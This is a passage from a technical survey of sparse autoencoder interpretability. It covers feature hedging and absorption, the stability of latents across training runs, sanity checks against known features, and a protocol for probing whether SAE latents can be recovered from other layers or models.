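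A third problem, hedging, arises when an SAE has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features. In one experiment, a general feature was present in 25 percent of the inputs, and a specific feature in a fifth of those. Ideally the latent would track the general feature alone. But suppose its direction is w<sub>1</sub> + t w<sub>2</sub>, scaled to length 1, and that the SAE uses the same direction to read and to rebuild the vector. The average squared error is then

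$$0.30 - \frac{0.25 + 0.10\,t + 0.05\,t^2}{1 + t^2}$$

The error is 0.05 for a pure latent (t = 0) but falls to 0.038 at t = 0.24, so training favors a latent that mixes in some of the specific feature. The trained SAE learned such a latent, with the specific feature at about a quarter of the general one's strength. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for the first includes a negative amount of the second.

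To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old column had been hedging, it should shift along the directions of the new latents as those latents take over their own features. The old columns shifted this way at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, most strongly at 4,096 or fewer.

| Problem | What the SAE does | What makes it worse | Effect on a one-latent probe |
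|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divides a concept among several latents | Fewer active latents | Misses the cases that other latents cover |
| Absorption | Silences a general latent where a specific one fires | More latents in total, fewer active | Misses scattered exceptions |
| Hedging | Mixes correlated features into one latent | Fewer latents in total | Responds partly to another feature |

Changing the size of the dictionary therefore tends to exchange one problem for another, as does allowing more latents to be active. In the spelling task, the letter latents of SAEs with few active latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, the letter latents missed fewer words but fired on wrong ones more often.

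A silent latent therefore does not show that the information is absent. With splitting, adding a second or third latent can recover the missed cases. With absorption, each exception may need its own latent, and the experimenter doesn't know the exceptions in advance. The number of exceptions is also uncertain, because Chanin and colleagues consider their absorption rates an underestimate. They counted absorption only when all of a letter's latents were silent and one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer.

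### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs found a model's true units, a larger SAE should keep the latents of a smaller one and add those the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further).

Completeness was tested with eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Latents from one SAE were inserted into a smaller one. Inserting a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its decoder column had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column of the smaller SAE. Latents with a closer match mostly duplicated existing ones. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent SAE. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure",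 and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse where it fired. Small SAEs therefore miss some features altogether.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 columns. It rebuilt the column for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

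The meta-SAE left 45 percent of the variance in the columns unexplained, so most latents probably contain more than these parts. The overlaps may also come from the language model itself. The experiments on compressed word lists showed that a network can store related features along overlapping directions, so a shared component between "Einstein" and "scientist" doesn't prove that the SAE has combined two of the model's features.

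Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Failure on a recoverability test with one dictionary is therefore little evidence of failure with others.

### Training from different random starting points

Even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a column whose cosine similarity with the latent's own column was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

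By this measure, 52.2 percent of the latents were stable, 9.8 percent were unstable, and the rest fell in between. These percentages depended on the type of SAE.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

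The ReLU SAE explains about the same share of the variance as the sparser TopK SAE, so weaker reconstruction can't account for the whole difference in stability. But the ReLU SAE needs nearly three times as many active latents to reach that share. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8 percent of the latents in the main TopK setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. They were not just noise, because together they spanned a relatively low-dimensional subspace of activation space that stayed roughly the same from run to run. Different runs may produce different latents that span the same subspace, just as different pairs of directions can describe the same plane. A property represented in this subspace may be recoverable from several latents together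 in every run, while the score of the best single latent changes from run to run.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer latents were stable, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stability is therefore evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned, while a plausible description alone is not.

Stability doesn't show that a latent is correct, though. Absorption and hedging both lower the training loss, so independent runs are likely to produce the same errors. A "starts with S" latent could appear in every run and fail to activate on "short" each time.

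### Massive activations

In the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large activation values account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lay along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different groups of latents, and the group it uses differs between training runs.

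Removing these latents also has large effects on the model, so they rank among the most important. In five strongly affected models, an average of 43 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, whereas only 19 to 27 would be expected among 50 latents chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterward, at least 73 percent of the top 50 had matches. The share of latents with matches across whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so massive activations explain only a small part of the differences between runs.

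These results show that an SAE can have a high reconstruction score despite a serious loss. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. A property that the model encodes outside that direction could be missing from the dictionary. The results don't show that sparse probes tend to pick unstable latents, because a probe chooses latents by how well they track a label, not by how much the model depends on them.

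### Known features and partly random dictionaries

Comparing SAEs with one another can't show whether any of them has found the true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active on each input. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents, with the correct number active on each input.

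In the simplest setting, all 3,200 features were equally common. A feature counted as recovered if one of the SAE's columns had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, which selects the largest scores across a whole batch of inputs instead of on each input, recovered only 3 but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common features. Every design explained about 71 percent of the variance in this setting.

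A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. But this layer is very crowded. By the compressed-sensing formula in the previous section, even sparse optimization with the true dictionary would need about 100 dimensions if the constant is 1, or 200 if it is 2. TopK's success shows that an SAE can learn the directions, but the other designs might do better if the layer had more dimensions.

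Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of them at or near random values. If sparse probing measured what an SAE had learned, these SAEs should have scored much worse than fully trained ones. The table gives averages over three training runs of BatchTopK SAEs. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy, one latent | Accuracy, five latents |
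|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 |

The researchers conclude that existing benchmarks can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their results support this for one-latent probing, where the fully trained SAE led the best handicapped version by only 0.03. But their statement that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 one-latent comparisons across three layers of two models.

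Two details also make the handicaps less severe than they sound. First, probes use latent activations, which the encoder computes, and the SAE with a fixed decoder still had a trained encoder. The SAE with a fixed encoder is therefore the fairer control for probing. It scored 0.08 below the trained SAE and about the same as single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 on this benchmark in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. Second, columns kept near their random start only had to maintain a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. This allows a perpendicular component of up to 0.6, so a column could still point substantially toward a real feature.

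A large dictionary can score above chance without learning a concept because the probe picks the best of many candidates. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the direction that separates two classes of text. The best of 73,728 random directions reaches about 0.09. If the classes lie ten standard deviations apart along the separating direction, and the activations vary equally in all directions, a typical random direction classifies about 54 percent of the texts correctly, and the best about 67 percent. Testing on held-out texts doesn't remove this effect, because the chosen direction really is correlated with the label. Only a comparison with a random dictionary of the same size can show how large the effect is.

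### The theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead assume that true features exist and ask what SAEs should then find. The same three researchers proved the results on linear accessibility described earlier.

They start from linear representation, with at most K of M features active on any input and no negative values. They also require that no two different combinations of K features produce the same vector, even approximately. The difference between two such combinations involves at most 2K features, so the formal condition is

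$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

where A is the matrix of feature directions and γ is a positive constant. If the inputs also vary enough, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary that meets the same kind of condition can describe every vector exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many of them on some input.

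The theorem's condition on the inputs is demanding, since every set of K features must occur together, with strengths that vary freely. In an example from Leask and colleagues, each input has one of three colors and one of three shapes, always at full strength. A dictionary of six latents, one for each color and shape, uses two per input, while a dictionary of nine combinations, such as "blue square", uses only one. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because two colors never occur together and the strengths never vary. If "blue" and "square" varied in strength independently, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce every mixture. The absorption of "starts with S" into "short" also depends on a missing combination, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

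Real SAEs have too few latents and reconstruct only approximately, so Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem about them. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all but the m most common features. An SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant C. A larger SAE should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The theorem requires that the SAE use the right number of active latents and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It also requires that no feature always accompany another, though a third theorem covers simple hierarchies.

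If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, an SAE with 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 100 features. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two latents as matching if their columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

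- **Dictionary size.** About 70 percent of the latents in an SAE of 4,096 had matches in all five larger SAEs.
- **Training data.** SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents. Principal components, a standard way of finding directions without sparsity, shared at most 15 percent and usually about 1 percent.
- **Hierarchies.** The researchers measured how well the best single latent identified categories at different levels, using word beginnings, places and species. On average, the two largest sizes did best at every level.

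In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on nearly all the tested words that began with "a". In an SAE with 2,048, the latent that best matched initial "a" fired on only 24 to 39 percent of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own latents. In an SAE with 131,072, a single latent again fired on at least 93 percent of each group, though the groups also had separate latents. The drop at 2,048 latents disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that splitting comes partly from too strict a limit on active latents.

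These predictions succeeded, but they don't prove that atomic features exist. About 30 percent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAE had no match in at least one larger SAE, and matching latents can still share the same error. The researchers note that the theory needs testing on residual streams, which most of the probing experiments use.

### Methods that aim for consistent dictionaries

If unstable latents come from a poor training procedure, a better procedure should produce fewer of them. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConSDL, a method that replaces the encoder with FISTA throughout training, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did. It then recalculates the strengths of the active latents without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. When it updates the dictionary, it penalizes pairs of latents that are active together and point in similar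 directions.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, about 60 active features and between 3,072 and 12,288 features in total. With equally common features, the average cosine similarity between a TopK SAE's columns and the true directions fell from 0.98 for the smallest set to 0.18 for the largest. ConSDL's recovery was nearly perfect in all 16 settings, including those where some features were much more common than others, whereas the earlier FISTA method learned worse dictionaries as the number of features grew. On real vision and language models, ConSDL's dictionaries agreed across runs 17.6 percent better than the average of six SAE designs.

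In these artificial data, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true features (0.90 for dictionaries), so agreement is a useful guide when the true features are unknown. But the features fired independently, so the data contained no hierarchies that could cause absorption. FISTA also penalizes total activation, so if a dictionary already has a combined column for "short" and "starts with S", FISTA will still use that one latent instead of two. The penalty on similar latents doesn't prevent this, because the two latents never fire together.

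Gerasimov and colleagues found a simpler way to get a stable dictionary. They pooled the latents from several training runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. An experimenter who uses this method must train several SAEs first, but gets latents that don't depend on a single random initialization.

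### Which findings conflict

Some of the apparent contradictions come from different measures. Gerasimov and colleagues report that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while Delisle and Tan report that the most important latents are the least stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared random samples of stable and unstable latents. Delisle and Tan's result concerns the 50 most important latents, a set that a small group tied to massive activations can dominate. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that more important latents were slightly more stable.

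The results of the studies with known features are also compatible. Korznikov and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both found that a TopK SAE recovered the features almost perfectly in their easiest settings, but much less well when some features were far rarer than others. Whether SAEs find the true features depends on how many there are, how common each is and how much room the layer has for them, and nobody knows these numbers for a real model.

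The evidence conflicts more on how much SAEs learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE may reach most of its performance while its columns stay close to their random starting directions. If that were true of most latents, they should rarely match across runs. Two columns that start out perpendicular and move toward the same new direction, until their cosine similarity to their starting directions falls to the 0.8 limit, end with a similarity to each other of only 0.36, below the 0.7 needed for a match. Yet more than half of the latents in GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run, so most of those columns must have moved well away from their random starts, at least in those smaller dictionaries. The benchmark may still be too insensitive to show the benefit of that movement.

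Leask et al. and Peng et al. agree that SAEs with small dictionaries miss features, but disagree about whether the latents in large dictionaries are compounds. Leask et al. used about 35 to 44 active latents at every dictionary size, whereas Peng et al. raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. Too few active latents would encourage compounds, so both studies may be right about their own dictionaries. Training a meta-SAE on a large dictionary that uses more active latents would test this explanation.

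The findings conflict most directly over absorption. Chanin and colleagues found more of it in wider SAEs and doubt that changing the size or sparsity can solve the problem, while Peng and colleagues found that general latents return in the widest SAEs. Chanin and colleagues used residual streams and dictionaries of up to about 65,000 latents, and counted cases in which another latent had taken over the general one's effect on the model. Peng and colleagues used text embeddings and up to 131,072 latents, and scored how well the best latent matched a label. That score can rise while some exceptions remain, and even in the largest SAE, the latent for "a" missed about 7 percent of the words that begin with "ap".

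## Predicting a sparse feature from another representation

Absorption makes a latent a faulty measure of the concept it is named after, but this matters less when the probe's target is the latent's own activity. The encoder determines exactly when the latent fires, so the activity of a "starts with S" latent is well defined even if the latent doesn't fire on "short". A probe can therefore test whether a second representation, the source, carries the information the latent responds to. A latent that appears in only one training run can also be a target, although recovering it reveals less about the model.

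### The protocol

Let h<sub>t</sub> be the vector at token t that the SAE encodes, and r<sub>t</sub> the source's vector for the same token. Latent i has the value z<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>). The binary target is 1 where this value is above zero and 0 elsewhere, and the probe for it is usually a logistic regression on the source:

$$\hat p_{i,t} = \sigma(b_i \cdot r_t + c_i)$$

The experiment then has six steps:

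1. Choose the latents before looking at any probe's score.
2. Run the first model and its SAE over a large body of text, and record each chosen latent's value at every token.
3. Run the source model over the same text and store its vectors at the matching tokens.
4. Divide the documents into training, validation and test sets.
5. Fit one probe per latent on the training documents, and set its decision threshold on the validation documents.
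6. Score each probe on the test documents, and report the spread across latents as well as the mean.

Step 4 splits the data by document, not by token, because many latents follow a document's subject. If tokens from one document were in both the training and test sets, a probe could score well by recognizing the document. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures a latent's tendency to follow the subject as the probability that it fires in both of two adjacent passages, minus the same probability for two passages from different documents.

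To predict how strongly a latent fires, the probe uses linear regression instead of logistic regression. Its R-squared over all tokens reflects both how well it predicts when the latent fires and how well it predicts how strongly. Computing R-squared only on tokens where the latent fires measures how well the probe predicts strength alone.

The choice of latents determines what an average score measures. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from an ordinary SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain its activity. Only 17.2 percent met both conditions. An average over random latents will therefore mostly reflect latents that track surface patterns or have no clear meaning.

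Gerasimov and colleagues use a simpler statistic, token entropy, which an experimenter can compute for every latent before choosing any. If q<sub>i</sub>(v) is the share of latent i's firings that fall on vocabulary item v, the entropy in bits is

$$H_i = -\sum_v q_i(v)\,\log_2 q_i(v)$$

A latent that fires equally often on two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that fires equally often on 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10 bits. Sampling latents from the full range of entropies keeps single-word detectors from dominating the result.

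The targets also cover only what the SAE has captured. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the SAEs left 6 percent of the variance on the task prompts unexplained at layer 0 and 53 percent at layer 22. A source could match every SAE latent at layer 22 and still lack much of what the layer contains.

### Why the source must differ from the SAE's own layer

A ReLU latent fires when w<sub>i</sub> · h + c<sub>i</sub> is above zero, where w<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>i</sub> are its encoder weights and offset. A JumpReLU latent fires when the same sum exceeds its threshold θ<sub>i</sub>. If the source is h itself, a linear probe with weights w<sub>i</sub> and offset c<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub> has a positive output exactly when the latent fires, so its AUC and F1 are both 1.

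This perfect score provides no information about the model, because the probe has only reproduced the encoder. An encoder with random weights would give the same result. A linear probe cannot exactly match a ReLU latent's firing strength, which stays at zero over half the space, but a probe that ends in a ReLU can.

The argument fails for TopK latents because their threshold changes from input to input. Suppose an SAE has three latents whose encoder directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with the first along the x-axis, and keeps only the largest score. On the input (0.5, 1.5), the first latent scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.05, so the first does not fire. On (0.5, −1.5), the third latent scores 1.05, so the first again does not fire. At the midpoint, (0.5, 0), the first latent still scores 0.5 but fires, because the others score −0.25. A linear probe's output at the midpoint is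 the average of its outputs at the two ends. It cannot be above the probe's threshold at the midpoint and below it at both ends, so no linear probe can match this latent.

A linear probe on the SAE's own layer may therefore predict a TopK latent imperfectly, but only because the latents compete with one another. An experimenter could instead predict the scores from before the TopK step, which Tillman and Mossing used as probe inputs. But these scores are linear functions of h, so predicting them from the same layer is fully circular.

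Neighboring layers are nearly circular as well. The residual stream at the next layer is h plus whatever the layer adds, u, so applying the old encoder weights to it gives

$$w_i \cdot (h + u) = w_i \cdot h + w_i \cdot u$$

The probe can still mostly copy the encoder unless the layer writes along w<sub>i</sub>, so high scores one layer later are expected and failures are more interesting.

The same-layer probe is still useful as a check on the procedure. Suppose fitted probes for ReLU latents reach a mean F1 of only 0.93 on their own layer, where 1 is possible. The shortfall comes from limited data or poor optimization, so a score of 0.90 from another source is close to the practical maximum. Wang and colleagues make a similar correction when they train SAEs to predict the activations of a neighboring passage. They divide each SAE's explained variance by that of a dense predictor with the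 same inputs and targets, because the raw figure depends on both the quality of the representation and the difficulty of the task.

### Sources that can give an informative answer

| Source | What a high score suggests | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | The property is readable before the SAE's layer | The current token is already known there |
| Much later layer | The model has kept the property | The residual stream carries old content forward |
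| Another token position | The model carries the property forward or anticipates it | A document's subject persists |
| Another model | Both models make the property readable | Tokens may not line up |
| Compressed or retrained copy | The property survived the change | A refitted probe can succeed where the old encoder fails |

In a left-to-right language model, the vector at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so a probe that uses that vector to predict a latent's activity five tokens later measures anticipation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a related experiment on Gemma. The researchers trained a linear layer to predict a later token from the residual stream, then measured how closely each SAE encoder direction lay within the subspace that the layer read. This method identifies latents that help predict later tokens.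 Those latents would be natural candidates for a test across positions, but the experiment doesn't show whether later latents can be predicted.

### Rare latents

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of a million tokens. A probe detects 99 percent of those firings and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the other tokens. It finds 990 of the 1,000 firings, but 1 percent of 999,000 is 9,990 false alarms. Only 9 percent of its positive answers are right, and

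$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 990}{2 \times 990 + 9{,}990 + 10} \approx 0.17$$

The probe's AUC is at least 0.98. Its accuracy is 99 percent, which is worse than the 99.9 percent of a probe that never predicts a firing. To be useful for finding the latent's firings, it needs a far lower false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
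| 0.1% | 999 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

F1 also depends on how often the latent fires. With the original error rates, a probe for a latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens would have an F1 of 0.95. Frequent latents can therefore look more recoverable than rare ones even when their probes separate active from inactive tokens equally well. Comparing latents of similar frequency avoids this.

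Balancing the test set hides the problem, because the first probe has an F1 of 0.99 on equal numbers of active and inactive tokens. Balancing the training data, or giving the rare class more weight in the loss, is legitimate, but it changes what the probe's output means. If each active token counts 999 times as much as an inactive one, the probe outputs 0.5 when the true probability that the feature is active is about 0.001. A threshold of 0.5 then produces many false positives, so step 5 sets the threshold on validation data in which the feature has its natural frequency.

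Predicting rare latents also requires a lot of text. For a latent that fires once in 1,000 tokens, a million tokens split 80/20 contain about 800 firings for training and 200 for testing. At one firing in 100,000 tokens, the test set would have about two, too few for a meaningful score.

### What the current token already predicts

The residual stream starts as a vector for the current token, and later layers still carry much of that information. If a latent fires on the word "Monday", a probe on almost any layer of any language model will predict it well. A high score would show only that the source representation encodes the current token.

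The remedy is a baseline that sees the token's identity and nothing else. For each vocabulary item v, it records how often the latent fired there in the training text:

$$\hat p_i(v) = \frac{\text{firings of latent } i \text{ on } v \;+\; \alpha\, m_i}{\text{occurrences of } v \;+\; \alpha}$$

Here m<sub>i</sub> is the latent's overall firing rate, and α is a small constant that pulls the estimate toward m<sub>i</sub> when v is rare. The probe's improvement over this table shows what the source adds from context.

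A latent might fire on "bank" only when the word means a financial institution. If "bank" occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens and has this meaning 600 times, the baseline gets its best F1, 0.75, by predicting a firing on every "bank". Its AUC is 0.9998, because it ranks every "bank" above all the other tokens. A probe with an AUC of 0.9998 might therefore use no information about context. Scoring the probe only on occurrences of "bank" tests whether it does, since the baseline's AUC there is 0.5.

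Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, give reason to expect a strong baseline. They studied a public collection of SAEs for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35 to 45 percent of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70 percent common pairs of tokens. They explain that some short sequences appear millions of times more often than others in SAE training text, so an SAE reduces its error most by memorizing the frequent ones. In larger dictionaries, fewer tokens activated each latent, so the baseline may well strengthen as dictionaries grow.

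At layer 8, 24 percent of the latents did not respond to any single token shown without context. A high score would be most informative for these latents. The other 76 percent are not all word detectors. The "bank" latent, for example, might fire on the word alone and still depend on context in a sentence, so each latent still needs its own baseline score.

Dooms and Wilhelm also propose an SAE that learns a separate vector for each vocabulary item and adds it to the reconstruction, so the latents can encode less about the token itself. In their versions for GPT-2 small, fewer than 5 percent of latents responded to any single token alone. Such an SAE could provide probe targets that depend on context, though the evidence about its latents comes mostly from one layer of a small model.

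Later work describes latents at both extremes. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines latents that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants. The baseline should predict these almost perfectly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports latents that track the first letter of the next token. The baseline would largely miss these, and a probe would beat it by using the model's prediction of the next token.

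Even latents that seem to respond to a subject may be partly predictable from a single word. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained SAEs on attention heads, using prompts about animals that never named the animal's class. It then compared the 32 latents that a class name activated most strongly with the 32 that fired most often on members of that class. The two sets shared 15 latents for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. This overlap includes any latents that fire for every class, so it probably overstates how much of the class's meaning the word alone supplies.

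### Probes and SAEs on known features

The artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench* show what this kind of probe can do when the true answers are available. They contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and many of the features are correlated or can fire only when a more general feature does. The benchmark's probe experiment is also a good template for one on real latents:

- It drew 2 million activations and used 80 percent for training.
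- It trained all 4,096 probes together as one weight matrix, with a loss that corrected for the rarity of each feature.
- For each feature, it tried 499 thresholds on 200,000 of the training activations and kept the one with the highest F1.

The mean F1 of 0.974 mentioned earlier comes from a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Mean accuracy was 0.9998. These figures imply that the average probed feature fired on roughly 0.4 percent of the activations, which is fairly rare but not as rare as the one-in-a-thousand latent in the earlier example. The probes covered only the quarter of features that fired most often.

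The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest feature. Matryoshka SAEs also train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. The comparison favors the probes, which had labels and tuned thresholds, while a latent counted as firing at any value above zero. The two averages may also cover different features. But the probes' success shows that the activations contained the information in a linearly readable form, so most of the SAE's errors must come from the SAE itself.

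These errors make a score against a latent harder to interpret. F1 stays the same if prediction and truth are swapped, because false alarms and misses simply trade places. A perfect detector of the true features would therefore have an F1 of about 0.88 against this SAE's latents, while a probe that copied the encoder, including its mistakes, would have an F1 of 1. When probes for real latents level off below 1, the source may lack the property, or it may represent the property more accurately than the latent does.

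Weak firings are a likely source of such mistakes. When the benchmark varied firing strengths more, F1 fell for every SAE design, because weak firings are hard to distinguish from interference. Reporting separate scores for strong and weak firings would show how much of a probe's error comes from the weak ones.

### Reading one model's latents from another

Few researchers have run this protocol on real language models and reported how well each latent can be recovered. Most related studies instead transfer latents from one model to another or match latents across models.

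An experimenter also has to decide whether to predict a latent token by token or once per document. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use latents to analyze collections of text, and record each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a document. Using this maximum as the target would increase the share of examples in which a rare latent fires. If a latent fires independently on one token in 1,000, it fires somewhere in 39 percent of 500-token documents. But the probe would no longer have to find where in the document the latent fired.

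Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, take a route that needs no latent labels. A stitch is a linear map plus an offset that converts one model's residual stream into an estimate of another's. They trained stitches between smaller and larger models of the same family on ordinary text. Let h<sub>A</sub> be the small model's vector, h<sub>B</sub> the large model's, and P h<sub>B</sub> + q the estimate of h<sub>A</sub>. Applying the small model's encoder to this estimate gives latent i the score

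$$w_i \cdot (P h_B + q) + c_i = (P^{\top} w_i)\cdot h_B + (w_i \cdot q + c_i)$$

which is a linear probe on the large model. One stitch therefore supplies a probe for every latent at once. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it has about 8 million weights, while separate probes for 16,384 latents would have 59 million. With enough data, a separately fitted probe should do at least as well, because it can choose any direction in the large model, including the one the stitch supplies.

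The stitch from the smaller model to the larger one lost more than the stitch in the other direction. When the 9B model continued from activations mapped up from Gemma-2-2B, its prediction loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28. When the 2B model continued from activations mapped down from the 9B model, its loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.73. More of the small model's information thus seems to be linearly readable from the large model than the large model's is from the small one, so a test should state which model supplies the latents.

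Chen and colleagues also transferred whole SAEs to the larger model. For the Gemma pair, they report an unexplained variance of 0.21 to 0.42, higher than that of a fully trained SAE. Unexplained variance measures how well the small model's latents reconstruct the large model's activations. The latents could all be perfectly recoverable and still leave out much of what the large model represents.

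Chen and colleagues' analysis of individual latents in the GPT-2 family is closer to a recoverability test. They used a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They classed latents that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic, then correlated each latent's contribution to next-token predictions before and after the transfer. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. A token-identity baseline would help explain the difference, because a latent for the last comma in a list can be partly predicted from the fact that the token is a comma.

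Another approach matches latents from two separately trained SAEs. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs each latent in one model with the most correlated latent in another. It compares models with the same tokenizer, so that each activation in one has an exact counterpart in the other, and removes pairs whose strongest activations fall on punctuation, spaces or padding. As a test of recoverability, this matching is a probe restricted to one latent, so it misses any property that the second SAE divides among several latents.

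Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, handled different tokenizers by cutting each model's tokens into windows that decode to the same text, then reading the activations at the last token of each window. They trained one dictionary for several models and froze it. To attach another model, they trained a new encoder and decoder for it, using the latents that the original models selected. When they attached Gemma-3, which they had held out, the median correlation between its latent values and those of the original models was 0.785, compared with 0.722 for a linear alignment into one of the original models. After rescaling, these correlations mean that about 62 and 52 percent of the variance is explained.

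Ognev and colleagues warn that such correlations can come from the procedure that selects which latents fire. If several models jointly determine the selection, latents will fire together across models even when the models' activations have little in common. The figures above were computed with latents selected separately for each model, but the researchers still list shared selection as a limitation. Their dictionary was also built to suit several models, so latents from an ordinary single-model dictionary may be harder to recover.

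### Which linear readouts survive compression

An SAE's reconstruction is itself a compressed copy of a representation, and Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a way to compare every possible target at once. Let X be a table with one row per token and one column per activation, n the number of tokens, and y a list of target values, such as a latent's activity on those tokens. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. Its predictions for any target are K<sub>X</sub> y, where

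$$K_X = X\,(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}$$

The prediction operator K<sub>X</sub> does not depend on the target. If the SAE's reconstruction of the table is X̂, the distortion for a given target is

$$\lVert K_X\, y - K_{\hat X}\, y \rVert^2$$

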